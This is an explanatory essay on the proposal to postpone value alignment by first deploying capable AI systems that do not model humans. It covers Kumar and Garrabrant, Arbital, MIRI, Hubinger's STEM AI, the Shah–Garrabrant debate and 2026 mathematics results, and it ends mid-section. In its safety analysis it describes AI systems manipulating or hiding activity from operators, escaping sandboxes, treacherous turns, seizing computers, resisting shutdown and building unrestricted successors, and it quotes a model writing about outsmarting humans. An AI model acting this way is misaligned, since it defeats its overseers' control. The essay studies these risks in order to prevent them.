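# Postponing value alignment by first deploying AI systems that do not model humans

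## The proposal and where it came from

AI alignment research tries to make advanced AI systems act as people intend, and much of it involves teaching them what people want. A few researchers have suggested postponing this teaching. A developer would first build a very capable AI system that has no working model of human minds or preferences, and use it for limited technical jobs in fields such as physics or engineering. The developer would work on teaching AI human values only once better tools and more time were available. No developer appears to be following this plan, and the researchers proposed it as a direction to investigate rather than a finished strategy.

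A *human model* is any part of an AI system that predicts or imitates human judgment, preferences or behaviour, whether the designers built it in or the system learned it in training. Examples include the component of a streaming service that predicts what a subscriber will watch next and whatever lets a chatbot write like a teenager. *Value learning* means getting an AI system to infer what people want from their behaviour, statements or feedback. A thermostat does this in a limited way when it infers from a month of adjustments that the household likes a cool bedroom.

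*Value alignment* is the more ambitious goal of making an AI system pursue what people would want on reflection. Software that pays the electricity bill on time without emptying the account has carried out one bounded task safely. It would be value-aligned with respect to money if it ran a family's finances for thirty years in a way the family would still endorse after thinking hard about it.

A *human-model-free system* has no models of humans, or models too limited to predict or influence people. A Go program that learned only by playing against itself comes close. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, the essay that makes the fullest case for such systems, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) note that the term is a matter of degree, because even an abstract puzzle carries a little information about its designer. Ramana Kumar worked at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant at the Machine Intelligence Research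 Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley.

### The plan and its premises

As a sequence of things somebody would have to do, the deferral plan runs like this:

1. Build a very capable human-model-free system, and check that it really has no usable human models.
2. Choose a decisive task, meaning one whose completion greatly changes the chance that the arrival of advanced AI goes well.
3. Write a specification: a statement of the goal precise enough for a machine to check whether it has met it. The people who choose the tasks and write the specifications are the operators.
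4. Use only human-model-free systems for the most capable work. This period is the restricted phase.
5. Spend the time gained on value learning and value alignment.
6. Build systems that model humans, or add human models to the existing ones. This is the transition, and it ends the restricted phase.

The plan depends on six premises. Somebody must be able to build a highly capable AI system that does not model humans. The system must be safer than one that does, or else the developer incurs a safety tax (the extra cost, delay or lost performance accepted for safety's sake) for no benefit. It must be able to do something decisive. People must be able to direct it, even though it cannot guess what they mean. The restriction on modeling humans must hold throughout this phase, and somebody must use the time to work on value alignment.

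All six premises have to be true together. If each had a 70 per cent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all six were true would be about 12 per cent. They are surely not independent, and nobody has published careful estimates for them, so the figure only illustrates how quickly moderate doubts compound. Most of the published argument concerns the safety premise, which is worth examining closely before the history.

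### Why leaving people out should make a first system safer

Kumar and Garrabrant start from the problem of checking a system's work. Suppose a developer wants an AI system to design the mass transit of a new city but is not certain that the system is safe. The developer runs it in a sandbox on invented city data, then on stranger invented data. The designs look reasonable and come with metrics and supporting arguments. The developer must then decide whether to use the system on the real city.

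How far a design's appearance is evidence of its quality depends a good deal on whether the system that produced it models humans. If the system does not, a design that looks good is decent evidence of a design that is good, since the system could not have optimized for how it looks to people. If the system does model humans, it may have partly tailored the design to the people judging it. The essay compares this to teaching to the test. A student who studies the material gets an exam mark that reflects knowledge of it. If the student drills on past papers instead, the mark reflects skill at passing exams, and the higher it climbs, the less it indicates about knowledge of the material. An AI system with a human model is like the student with the past papers. Kumar and Garrabrant say the developer loses an *independent audit*, because the system's outputs now share information with the human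 judgment that checks them.

Suppose half of all candidate designs are good and the judges approve every good one. If they also approve one bad design in ten, then ten of every eleven approved designs are good. If the system has learned what judges like, and they now approve eight bad designs in ten, only five of every nine approved designs are good. The gain from keeping the system ignorant of the judges depends on their catching most bad designs, and it doesn't extend to flaws that no transit engineer would notice.

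Leaving out human models does not remove the pressure to fool the audit. When people repeatedly reject a flawed design, debug the system and try again, they select for versions whose flaws they miss. Kumar and Garrabrant concede this but argue that such selection is weaker, because it acts only between versions, whereas a system with a human model can optimise against its judges during every run.

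Kumar and Garrabrant next argue that a developer with a sound theory of safe AI might still make a mistake in the code, so it matters how bad designs close to the intended one would be. If a system meant to carry out one bounded task mistakenly pursues some objective without limit, they would rather that objective were something abstract, like puzzle-solving, than something tied to human preferences. Their toy example is a sign error that makes the system pursue the exact opposite of what its designers wrote down.

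OpenAI researchers encountered a small version of this the same year. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that a code change flipped the sign of the reward a language model was learning to maximise. That alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of a penalty term that interacts with the reward, so the model kept writing natural language while optimising for negative sentiment. The paper calls the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output". A Go program with the wrong sign would only lose at Go, so the incident supports the narrow claim that errors do more harm when the objective carries information about what people like and dislike. It does not show that an objective about puzzles is safe, because a machine that solved puzzles without limit could do plenty of damage in the process.

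An accurate record of human values creates another exposure. If a powerful system cares about satisfying those values, outsiders can gain from threatening them.

The most obvious danger is manipulation. A good psychological model of people would help an AI system predict what mistakes its operators will make and which loopholes they will overlook, making it better at hiding its activity from them or breaking out of a supposedly secure computer. The essay also raises two worries that are more speculative. The first is that a detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "mind crime". The second is that predicting goal-directed creatures might produce goal-directed subsystems inside the machine, though Kumar and Garrabrant think this adds little risk.

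Two years later Garrabrant said that the essay had left out the strongest reason to avoid modeling humans. Developers will want to inspect the reasoning inside an advanced system, so they need a line between acceptable and unacceptable reasoning that their tools can detect. If all reasoning about people is forbidden, the overseer has to tell thinking about physics from thinking about people, which use very different concepts. If the system may reason about people for good purposes, the overseer has to tell honest reasoning about them from manipulative reasoning, and both would draw on the same knowledge of what people believe, want and fail to notice. Garrabrant thought that twenty years of hard work might make it possible to distinguish reasoning about physics from reasoning about people, even in a superintelligent system, but he saw no hope of distinguishing honest reasoning from manipulative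 reasoning.

This changes what the restriction is for. Kumar and Garrabrant had written that human modelling lies "very close to human manipulation in design space", which seems to mean that a system with human models might slip from modelling people into manipulating them. The later argument is about what an observer can distinguish, and it holds even if this rarely happens.

It also counts against much ordinary safety work. Many alignment methods have people judge both a system's answer and the steps it took to reach it, and that feedback gives the system a lot of information about the people who provide it. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who doubted the whole approach, conceded this point when Garrabrant raised it.

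Garrabrant acknowledged that avoiding human models carries its own risk. A system that cannot learn from people how to reason has to discover how through a long search, and the reasoning it finds may be alien and hard to follow. He regarded this risk as different in kind from the risk of modelling humans, and he was not confident which was smaller. The oversight argument is therefore only as good as the tools for reading a system's internal reasoning. Unless those tools can at least recognise what a system is thinking about, an overseer cannot enforce the separation between reasoning about physics and reasoning about people.

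### From the behaviorist genie to STEM AI

The idea of keeping an AI system ignorant of minds is older than the 2019 essay. It appears on Arbital, an online encyclopedia where Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, set out much of his thinking on alignment. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that follows a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with bounded effort. A "Sovereign", by contrast, pursues long-term goals in the world on its own judgment.

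Yudkowsky thought the more limited machine might be easier to make safe, partly because it can ask its users what they meant and needs no more power than the task requires. Its goal might also be simpler to describe. Telling a machine what it means to cure cancer without killing the patients is hard, but probably easier than giving it a complete account of what is good. Even so, he thought the change might bring the problem down only from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

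The deferral plan comes directly from one subtype of this machine. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* defines it as an AI that does not model minds in more detail than some approved class of models allows. The name alludes to B. F. Skinner's school of psychology, whose members avoided discussing what goes on inside people's heads. According to Arbital, the restriction could ease the problems of mind crime, deception and manipulation of the programmers, runaway self-improvement, and the modelling of hostile superintelligences elsewhere in the universe. The machine could still understand material objects and technology extremely well.

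The genie proposal is stricter because it also limits the AI's models of other AI systems and of itself, while the deferral plan rules out only models of humans. Yudkowsky listed the genie's drawbacks as well as its hoped-for benefits. Most other safety problems would remain, and the restriction would block several obvious ways of making progress on human values.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, left a sceptical comment under the definition. He wrote that he would be shocked if people accepted such a large loss of efficacy for safety. He also doubted that the restriction made the problem much easier. If developers could control an AI system only until it started thinking about people, he wrote, that would be a sign of something deeply wrong, which would probably hurt them one way or another. This is a serious objection to the premise that such systems are safer. Garrabrant's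 oversight argument is a partial answer, since the restriction could still help without correcting a system's bad aims if it makes them easier to spot.

The two men had a longer dispute in December 2015 about whether predicting people is dangerous at all. Christiano imagined a genie that behaves safely while it consults people, then supposed that it replaced most of the consultations with predictions of what the person would have said and consulted a real person only occasionally. He claimed that the altered genie would fail catastrophically only if a prediction was wrong or the original genie would have failed too. Yudkowsky (2015) replied that this is true "so long as nothing goes wrong". If the system only simulates a person's answers to ninety-nine questions, the real person may answer the hundredth differently than if they had answered the others themselves. If Christiano was right,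 a ban on human models adds little safety and places a heavy burden on operators, who have to supply every instruction that a predictor could have filled in.

MIRI added an order of events in *MIRI's 2017 Fundraiser* (2017), reasoning backwards from a good long-run future to what would have to happen first. In the resulting plan, developers first choose AI designs that people can understand and build an aligned AGI with the bare minimum of capabilities. That system carries out a small set of concrete science and engineering tasks. The technology it produces ends what MIRI called the acute risk period, the years in which AGI could cause an existential catastrophe. In the stable period that follows, people improve their judgment and solve the full alignment problem before they settle what the long-run future should look like.

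MIRI justified the delay by arguing that almost nothing is certain about which long-run outcomes are desirable, and that anyone who rushed to lock in an answer would probably get both the goal and the means badly wrong.

Some readers took the sequence for MIRI's own programme, or took "minimal" as permission to do little safety work. Rob Bensinger of MIRI corrected both readings in *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*. He explained that the sequence described what MIRI would be least surprised to see if things went well, and that developers should keep capabilities to a minimum while also working as hard as they could on safety. The sequence sets no limit on what the first system may know about people. The deferral plan combines the sequence's timetable with the behaviorist genie's restriction.

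Kumar and Garrabrant observed that by 2019 the leading practical approaches to alignment, including AI debate and training reward models on human feedback, all involved modelling humans in their basic setup. Work that avoided this was mostly theoretical, so they called for engineering research on it. They also wanted efforts to make human models less likely to arise by default, for example by training AI in computer-generated virtual worlds instead of on human text and video. They thought a project should decide early whether to use human models, because a half-hearted attempt would give the worst of both options. They did not present their arguments as decisive, and a large part of the essay is about how hard it would be to get useful work out of a system without human models.

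Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at MIRI, turned the suggestion into something closer to a training procedure, which he named STEM AI. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) describes training a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering or mathematics, while its developers use transparency tools to make sure it is not reasoning about anything else. He hoped that a system without human models would be much less able to trick people. Leaving them out might also make it easier to keep goal-seeking processes from forming inside the model, since a system that models agents is more likely to become one.

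Hubinger also pointed out that a sandboxed model that considers only permitted subjects could still create other models that consider forbidden ones. Of the eleven proposals he compared, STEM AI was the only one that could not help with alignment research, because its safety comes from never reasoning about people, and aligning AI with people requires such reasoning.

In February 2021 Garrabrant and Shah debated the approach in a recorded conversation. Garrabrant gave a moderate probability to the claim that very capable systems are significantly easier to align when they do not model humans. He gave a small but not negligible probability to the claim that such systems could do something decisive, and he thought that was enough to justify research. He agreed that the approach in a sense postponed the problem, since human values have to get into the future at some point. He also said that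 he did not make plans himself and wanted other people to do that.

Garrabrant initially suggested that developers who had never heard of AI safety would have built something close to the systems he had in mind. Shah thought they would have turned to human feedback anyway, because it is much easier than writing a reward by hand, and Garrabrant came to agree during the conversation.

Developers have since done what Shah expected. The leading systems of 2026 learn from enormous quantities of human writing and then from human feedback on their answers, and they develop models of human judgment from the start. Human feedback is now so common that researchers work on its defects. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method that tolerates annotations recording the reverse of the real preference, an error the paper calls ubiquitous. A developer who wanted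 to begin the deferral plan today would have to train systems without the writing or the feedback, or find a way to remove what the systems had learned about people.

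## Deciding what can be postponed and what must be solved first

Before taking on that work, a developer needs to know which problems the plan would let it postpone. Postponement makes sense only if those problems can be separated from the ones that a system without human models has from its first day. If such a system needed an account of human values to work safely, deploying it first would not postpone value alignment.

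On Arbital, Yudkowsky advised people to do this sorting by first thinking about a Sovereign and listing every problem it raises, and only then checking which problems are easier for the more limited machine. He worried that anyone who started with the limited machine would drop problems from the list too soon.

### What a restricted system still has to get right

The deferral plan postpones some large questions, including what people would want on reflection, what the long-run future should look like, and how a machine could learn either from what people say and do. The operators of a bounded engineering task can do without these answers for a while.

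According to Arbital, a behaviorist genie would still need "most of genie theory and corrigibility to be solved". Genie theory is the theory of machines that safely carry out limited orders. A corrigible system tolerates correction, or even helps with it.

Arbital's stock example is a machine that paints cars pink. It has to identify the right cars and stop once they are pink, rather than paint everything within reach to make sure. It should disturb little else. If it rewrites its own code, the new code has to keep these limits.

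Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* adds that the operators should be able to abort the job. An off switch is not enough, because the AI might shut down but leave nanomachines running. A plan is abortable if the AI can, at any moment, quickly convert it into one with little effect on the world. The AI also should not improve itself or take control of resources beyond what the painting requires, and it should ask before developing any new technology.

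A machine that does not model humans could still fail at every one of these. Taylor (2016) distinguishes *value specification*, which makes it easier to write down the intended goal, from *error tolerance*, which keeps a system from doing great harm when the goal is somewhat wrong. The deferral plan postpones the most ambitious part of value specification. It relies on error tolerance more than other plans do, since nobody expects the restricted system's goal to capture everything people care about.

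The separation is hardest to maintain for side effects. Suppose painting a car warms the garage by two degrees and wakes a baby next door. A purely physical measure of disturbance might count the warm garage as the larger effect. Critics of Kumar and Garrabrant's essay argued that any usable measure has to ignore most details of the world, and that people choose which ones based on their values. Shah worried that a measure strict enough to prevent every catastrophe would probably stop the system from ever doing anything.

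Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about this on Arbital in 2015. Christiano saw little hope of telling a machine to do no harm unless it could predict what its user would call harm. Yudkowsky instead proposed a machine that avoids needless effects of any kind and reports the large effects it expects, so that a person can check them. It would sometimes avoid harmless things and ask unnecessary questions. He accepted that even this was harder than it looks, and that a naive version would rearrange the whole universe to minimise "impact".

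Yudkowsky's approach leaves value judgments to the operator, and the machine only has to list the consequences truthfully. This seems to me the more promising of the two approaches for a restricted system, although it protects people only from effects that the machine predicts and the operator understands. One sign that the approach was failing would be engineers repeatedly adding special entries to the impact measure for things such as sleeping babies and clean rivers. Each entry records a human preference, so a long enough list would amount to the human model they had set out to avoid.

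Even supporters of postponement are uncertain how much work it would save. Yudkowsky thought it more likely than not that a Sovereign is much harder to build than a low-impact task machine. But he also thought it possible that nearly all the difficulty lies in getting an AI to do anything its designers specify, and to keep doing it as the AI changes. In that case, he wrote, moving from the task machine to the Sovereign might add only 1 per cent to the real difficulty, so the plan would postpone only a small part of the problem.

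### Hubinger's assessment of STEM AI

Restricting a system to science and engineering leaves two alignment problems that Hubinger treats separately. *Outer alignment* is the problem of choosing a training objective such that people would like what a model did if it really pursued that objective. *Inner alignment* is the problem of ensuring that training produces a model that pursues the objective, rather than one that scores well while pursuing something else.

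He thinks STEM AI probably fails the outer test because, in the limit, the best solvers of technical problems would tend to adopt intermediate goals that bring them into conflict with people. A system looking for the most accurate solution to an equation would benefit from having more computers and from not being switched off, and it could pursue both without modeling who owned the computers.

The proposal therefore depends on inner alignment. If the developers can stop this kind of optimisation from arising in practice, the system might be safe overall despite its objective. Restricting the system to permitted subjects is not enough, because it could still build other models that are not restricted. For example, if operators ask it for software to run a chemical plant, it might write a program that learns from the plant's sensors. Even if the system has never modelled humans, that program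 may learn the habits of the night-shift workers. Hubinger notes that every scheme of this type has trouble extending its safety guarantees to the models that a model creates, and he considers this problem especially serious for STEM AI.

He suggests two possible remedies. In the first, developers could try to prevent the model from running any optimisation of its own, so that it only predicts and describes. Nobody knows whether prediction and description can be separated from optimisation in this way. A model that can identify the best action in some situation probably has to search for it, and engineers routinely ask questions that require this.

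The other remedy is to permit optimisation as long as it is *myopic*, meaning that the model picks its output by a fixed standard and ignores the output's consequences. In Hubinger's proposals for this, the standard is how closely an answer matches what a large tree of people consulting one another would say. A STEM AI could not use that standard without modelling people. In mathematics, the standard might instead be whether a proof checker accepts the output. For turbine design, it would have to be something like a simulator's score, and a strong optimiser may find designs that exploit the simulator's mistakes.

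Either remedy would have to work before the restricted phase began, so neither belongs among the postponed problems.

### The objection that the fault lies deeper

In his comment on Arbital, Christiano called a loss of control that begins only when a system thinks about people "a super scary bug", and assumed that MIRI would agree.

Withholding models of humans from an AI system that would misuse them is much like keeping the combination to a safe from a dishonest clerk. The precaution is sensible, but the clerk is still dishonest and may find something else to steal.

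Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 30 per cent chance that the restricted system's aims are bad. If its ignorance of people prevents disaster in half of those cases, the risk of disaster falls to 15 per cent. If a system with bad aims can usually do its damage in other ways, such as seizing computers or building an unrestricted successor, its ignorance might prevent disaster in only one case in ten, and the risk would still be 27 per cent. In effect, Christiano's objection is that the second figure is closer to the truth.

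Supporters of the restriction reply that the first developers can manage with an imperfect solution and need an easier problem, because they will be short of time and have almost no experience with very capable systems. Alignment also comes in degrees. A method may work on a system with a narrow set of abilities but fail on one with stronger or more varied abilities, so it makes sense to begin with the narrower system.

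A hurried attempt to encode everything people value might come out 95 per cent right, and so might a hurried attempt to build a low-impact system that does not model its operators. Some proponents of postponement expect the flawed attempt at human values to risk far more suffering. They have also conceded that nobody knew how to precisely define a ban on thinking about a whole subject, or how to align a very capable system for modest tasks even with such a ban in place.

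I think this reply answers the objection for a short, bounded job but not for anything longer. A safeguard that does not correct a system's aims can still be useful for the few months the system spends designing one machine, but it becomes less reliable the longer the system runs and the more capable it gets.

### Why the plan needs a capability ceiling

In his 2021 conversation with Garrabrant, Shah mostly accepted that a system that doesn't model humans would be less risky if it were only somewhat smarter than humans. He had in mind the danger of a *treacherous turn*, in which a system behaves well until it can successfully act against people. To do this, the system has to predict how people will respond.

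He was far more afraid of STEM AI than of a system that learned from human feedback, if both were arbitrarily smarter than humans. He thought it reasonable to worry that a STEM AI this capable would have goals that more resources would help it achieve. To get those resources, it would have to learn about the outside world, including the people in it. It could learn about them very quickly and then turn on them. Developers who train with human feedback can at least hope they have given their system a real intention to help, whereas the developers of a STEM AI would not have tried to.

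Garrabrant did not dispute this, and said he definitely did not want to use such systems forever. As a deliberately silly example of a stopping point, he imagined turning Jupiter into a computer that runs a vast number of simulated people who consult one another. Neither man had a good idea of how much intelligence that would take.

The deferral plan needs a capability ceiling as well as a ban on human models. The system must be capable enough to complete a decisive task, but not so capable that its ignorance of people no longer protects them. There may be no capability level that meets both conditions.

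The capability ceiling depends on how long the system would need to learn about people, compared with how long its overseers would need to notice. Monthly inspections of its reasoning would give them many chances to catch a system that needs a year to become a competent manipulator, but would be useless if it needs only an afternoon. Scores on physics problems would not reveal how fast the system learns, so a developer would also have to measure how quickly it masters unfamiliar subjects, and should treat a sudden jump in that speed as a reason to stop. The ban on self-improvement matters for the same reason, since a system that makes itself a faster learner raises its capability past the level its developers tested.

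There may be less room than this suggests. A participant in the discussion pointed out that a system able to reason about agents in general might attack whoever was running its sandbox without knowing they were human. Shah thought a developer following this approach should probably forbid reasoning about agency altogether. Garrabrant was unsure whether any system could do something very powerful without such reasoning. If none can, the decisive task is beyond what this approach can achieve, and the plan fails however well the developers handle everything else.

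### When waiting beats trying now

Even a risky restricted phase could be the better choice if attempting value alignment immediately were riskier still. A simple formula makes the comparison explicit. Let

- *r* be the chance that the restricted phase causes no catastrophe,
- *b* the chance that it buys real time for work on value alignment,
- *q*₁ the chance of later success if it does,
- *q*₂ the chance of later success if it does not, and
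- *q*₀ the chance of success for a developer who tries now.

Deferral then has the better chance of a good outcome when

*r*[*b* · *q*₁ + (1 − *b*) · *q*₂] > *q*₀.

The expression in square brackets is the average chance of later success, and multiplying it by *r* accounts for the possibility that the world never gets that far. Solving for *b* gives

*b* > (*q*₀/*r* − *q*₂) / (*q*₁ − *q*₂),

provided that extra time helps, so that *q*₁ is larger than *q*₂.

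With the purely illustrative values *r* = 0.9, *q*₁ = 0.8, *q*₂ = 0.35 and *q*₀ = 0.4, deferral has a 72 per cent chance of success if the phase buys time and a 31.5 per cent chance if it does not, compared with 40 per cent for trying now. A developer who defers risks 8.5 percentage points to gain 32, which is worthwhile if *b* exceeds about 0.21.

Setting *q*₂ below *q*₀ reflects a danger Hubinger describes. The technology that a STEM AI produces could make advanced AI much easier to build without making it more likely to be aligned. A restricted phase that did not allow more time for alignment work could therefore leave the world worse off than before.

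The table shows how the minimum value of *b* moves when one input changes by 0.1 and the others stay put.

| Input changed | Minimum *b* if the input is 0.1 lower | Minimum *b* if the input is 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|
| *q*₀, success if one tries now | none: deferral always wins | 0.46 |
| *q*₂, later success without extra time | 0.35 | none: deferral always wins |
| *r*, no catastrophe during the phase | 0.33 | 0.11 |
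| *q*₁, later success with extra time | 0.27 | 0.17 |

The advantage of waiting is most sensitive to *q*₀, the chance of success now. Raising *q*₀ by 0.1 reduces the advantage by 0.1, while the same increase in any other input changes it by less, because the formula multiplies that input by another number below one.

This helps to explain why Shah and Garrabrant agreed about so many of the risks but disagreed about what to work on. Shah traced the disagreement to his greater optimism about AI safety in general, and he preferred an approach that was likely to work and might halve the risk over one that was unlikely to work but might reduce it further. Garrabrant knew of no plan he thought was likely to work. Neither quantified the disagreement this way, but if *q*₀ is 0.7, deferral is the better choice only if *b* exceeds 0.95, and if *q*₀ is above 0.72, no value of *b* is high enough. If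 *q*₀ is 0.3, deferral is the better choice even if the phase is certain to gain no time.

Deferral also requires the restricted phase to be safe enough. If *r* is 0.5, deferral breaks even only when extra time is certain, and below 0.5 it is always the worse choice. All the problems that cannot be postponed, from side effects to unrestricted successors, affect *r*, so 0.9 is a generous figure for a developer who has not solved most of them.

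The estimates of *r* and *q*₀ also depend on each other, because a developer able to align a system with human values today could presumably also run a restricted one safely. On that assumption, *q*₀/*r* is the chance that a developer good enough to survive the restricted phase would have succeeded by trying to align a system with human values now. With the illustrative values, this chance is 44 per cent, which implies that human values are a large and separate part of the difficulty. In Yudkowsky's 1 per cent case, the ratio would be close to one, so waiting could gain almost nothing even if later success were certain.

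## Building a technical system without human models and checking it

This arithmetic matters only if someone can build the restricted system. The five broad approaches are self-play, simulation, scientific measurements, proof search and filtered text. They differ in what the system trains on, what supplies the reward, and how much the system can learn about people. So far, the approaches that reveal the least about people have produced narrow systems, while the broadest technical ability has come from models trained on human writing.

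### Learning from rules, simulators and measurements

A system trained by self-play receives very little information about people. The developer supplies a program that applies the rules of a game exactly. The system plays against copies of itself, and its reward is the result of each game. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in October 2017, began with random moves. Its training could have taught it almost nothing about its developers except that they thought Go was worth playing. After three days of training, it won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

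Few technical problems have exact rules and a clear winner. In the 2021 conversation, Garrabrant and a member of the audience discussed extending the method to problems that a computer could solve by brute force given unlimited time, such as differential equations. The system would learn shortcuts by practising. Garrabrant did not know how to get from these problems to something as useful as reliable brain scanning.

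A system can be trained in a physics simulator instead of with exact rules, using a score written by engineers as the reward. In 2022 DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported training a controller in simulation that then ran the 19 magnetic coils of a real experimental fusion reactor. The controller was rewarded for keeping the plasma in the shape and position the engineers wanted.

Simulators also reveal information about people, because engineers fill them with things that people use. A simulated chair indicates roughly how long a human leg is. A simulated turbine with an access hatch indicates that something the size of a person has to climb in to repair it. The code may also contain comments such as "operators keep ignoring this alarm", which would matter if the system could read its own software.

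In October 2025, DeepMind's agents discovered a new learning rule from their own experience of 57 Atari games, and it outperformed human-designed rules on that benchmark. This is among the strongest recent results from systems trained without human data. The rule makes agents better at learning, but the researchers demonstrated it on games and similar tasks, which are very different from general science.

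Scientific measurements can also supply the training signal. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured, together with large databases of protein sequences, and penalised it for the distance between its predictions and the measurements. In a blind test in 2020, its median score was 92.4 out of 100, close to the accuracy of laboratory methods. The data still reflect human choices, since biologists tend to measure proteins that matter to medicine or that crystallise easily. A system might infer that biologists care more about human proteins than about those of other animals, but it would learn almost nothing about what biologists believe.

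AlphaFold predicts the shapes of molecules, but it cannot decide which protein is worth studying or plan an experiment. A decisive task would probably require both.

### Proof search and two olympiads

Mathematics is a more general domain, and its proofs can still be checked exactly. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. A system that searches for proofs needs the axioms and usually a library of known theorems, and it gets a reward when Lean accepts a finished proof.

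Information about people enters the system through the library. Lemmas are named after their discoverers, and authors apologise in comments for ugly arguments. A developer could delete the names and comments, but the choice of concepts would still reflect human judgment, because mathematicians have defined the patterns they find useful and ignored countless others.

One critic of Kumar and Garrabrant's essay argued that practically every concept is human in this sense, except possibly quantum field theory. A supporter replied that the aim was to avoid particular hazards such as manipulation, so it was wrong to set a standard that only fundamental physics could meet. That seems right for definitions of prime numbers, since they don't help anyone deceive a referee.

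AlphaGeometry, which DeepMind described in January 2024, is the best example of proof search with little human data. DeepMind trained the system's language model, which predicts the next symbol of geometric notation, entirely on about 100 million machine-generated examples. The system solved 25 of 30 past olympiad geometry problems, while the best earlier program had solved 10. The method worked because a computer can draw random figures and deduce what is true of them, but most of mathematics has no equally convenient source of problems.

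DeepMind tried to go further with the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school pupils that has six problems worth seven points each.

| | AlphaProof with AlphaGeometry 2, 2024 | Gemini Deep Think, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 28 of 42 (silver-medal standard) | 35 of 42 (gold-medal standard) |
| Problems solved | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Time | Up to three days for a problem | The contestants' time limit |
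| Language of the proofs | Formal, after people had translated the problems | English |
| Role of a pretrained language model | AlphaProof's starting point, and the translator of its practice problems | The whole system |

AlphaProof learned by trial and error, as AlphaGo Zero did, but only its reward, which came from Lean checking its attempts, was free of human information. DeepMind began with a model pretrained on code and mathematical text, then trained it on proofs that people had written in Lean. A version of Gemini, DeepMind's general language model, turned about a million problems written in ordinary language into formal statements for AlphaProof to practise on.

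Deep Think worked in ordinary language throughout the contest, without the formal checker. DeepMind had also given it a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and some general advice about olympiad questions. Between the two contests, DeepMind moved from a system that relied partly on human text to one that relied on it throughout, and the score went up.

OpenAI reached the same score in 2025 by a similar route. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reported that OpenAI's experimental language model wrote proofs in ordinary language without internet access or tools, and that three former olympiad medallists graded them. OpenAI described the model as a general-purpose reasoner with no special training for the contest. One of its researchers said that the same reinforcement learning system had helped train ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries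 out tasks for users. So OpenAI used the same training system for proving theorems and for serving people, which the deferral plan would have to keep separate.

### What produced the results of 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI credited another general-purpose reasoning model with disproving an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who had tried and failed to disprove the conjecture, told reporters he was impressed.

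Benchmarks were becoming a poor guide to how fast such models improved. OpenAI had earlier set a record on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that it had funded, according to The Decoder. By the autumn of 2026, its models' scores on its existing mathematics benchmarks had little room left to rise. OpenAI therefore expanded its tests to include problems that nobody had solved, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

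In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a group of about 10,000 agents, running on an unreleased internal model, that could read a stored copy of the internet and run code. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages. Researchers gave different groups different versions of the question, moved agents to the most promising problem and passed useful ideas between groups. OpenAI thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that de-identified data from other mathematicians' use of its products had helped improve its models. The announcement does not describe the internal model's training data, but nothing in it suggests that the system lacked models of humans.

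OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the internal model also produced the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released on 6 October. OpenAI had posed roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal, and the manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results. Most came from a single fixed procedure that used about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result. If each family answers one of the problems, the success rate is about 9 per cent, which is high for open questions in research mathematics.

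Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found in *On mass-produced math* that 42 per cent of the results have complete Lean proofs, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders cannot tell how much the prompts' wording contributed to the rest.

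A verifier can reward a system for proving a formal statement, but even when the Lean proof is complete, a person still has to check that the statement is the one people meant. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his colleagues found that the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the proof in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code probably does contain a solution.

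The release also raises the question of who chose the problems. The choice of problems is one way information about people enters a technical system. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), some mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of certain questions and suggested that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not respond when *Scientific American* asked about this. A system that sets its own problems would need less input from its operators, but if it learned mathematics from papers, it also learned from people what makes a problem worth solving.

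In 2021, Shah said he would probably bet against training a system to do good scientific reasoning in general without learning it from people, though he accepted that this could work for some problems and gave AlphaFold as an example. He thought learning from humans was much easier than the alternative, which would require something like evolution to discover how to reason. Garrabrant replied that researchers could avoid starting from nothing by building in some of what they already knew about making decisions.

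Five years later, Shah's bet looks good. No system trained without human text seems to have produced anything in 2026 comparable to the Navier–Stokes result or the October manuscripts. Even systems advertised as independent of human data tend to start from a model trained on a great deal of it. Absolute Zero, which researchers at Tsinghua University and elsewhere described in 2025, invents its own coding exercises and checks the answers by running the code, but it starts from an ordinary pretrained language model. While working on these exercises, one version wrote about outsmarting "less intelligent humans".

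The evidence that a general system cannot be built without human data is weaker. Human text worked so well that companies had little reason to spend comparable sums on the alternative, so nobody knows what such spending would have achieved. A developer following the deferral plan would have to pay to find out, or start with human text and try to remove the information about people.

### Filtering people out of text

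In the second option, the developer starts by removing material about people from a large text corpus. The system is then rewarded for how accurately it predicts the next word or symbol.

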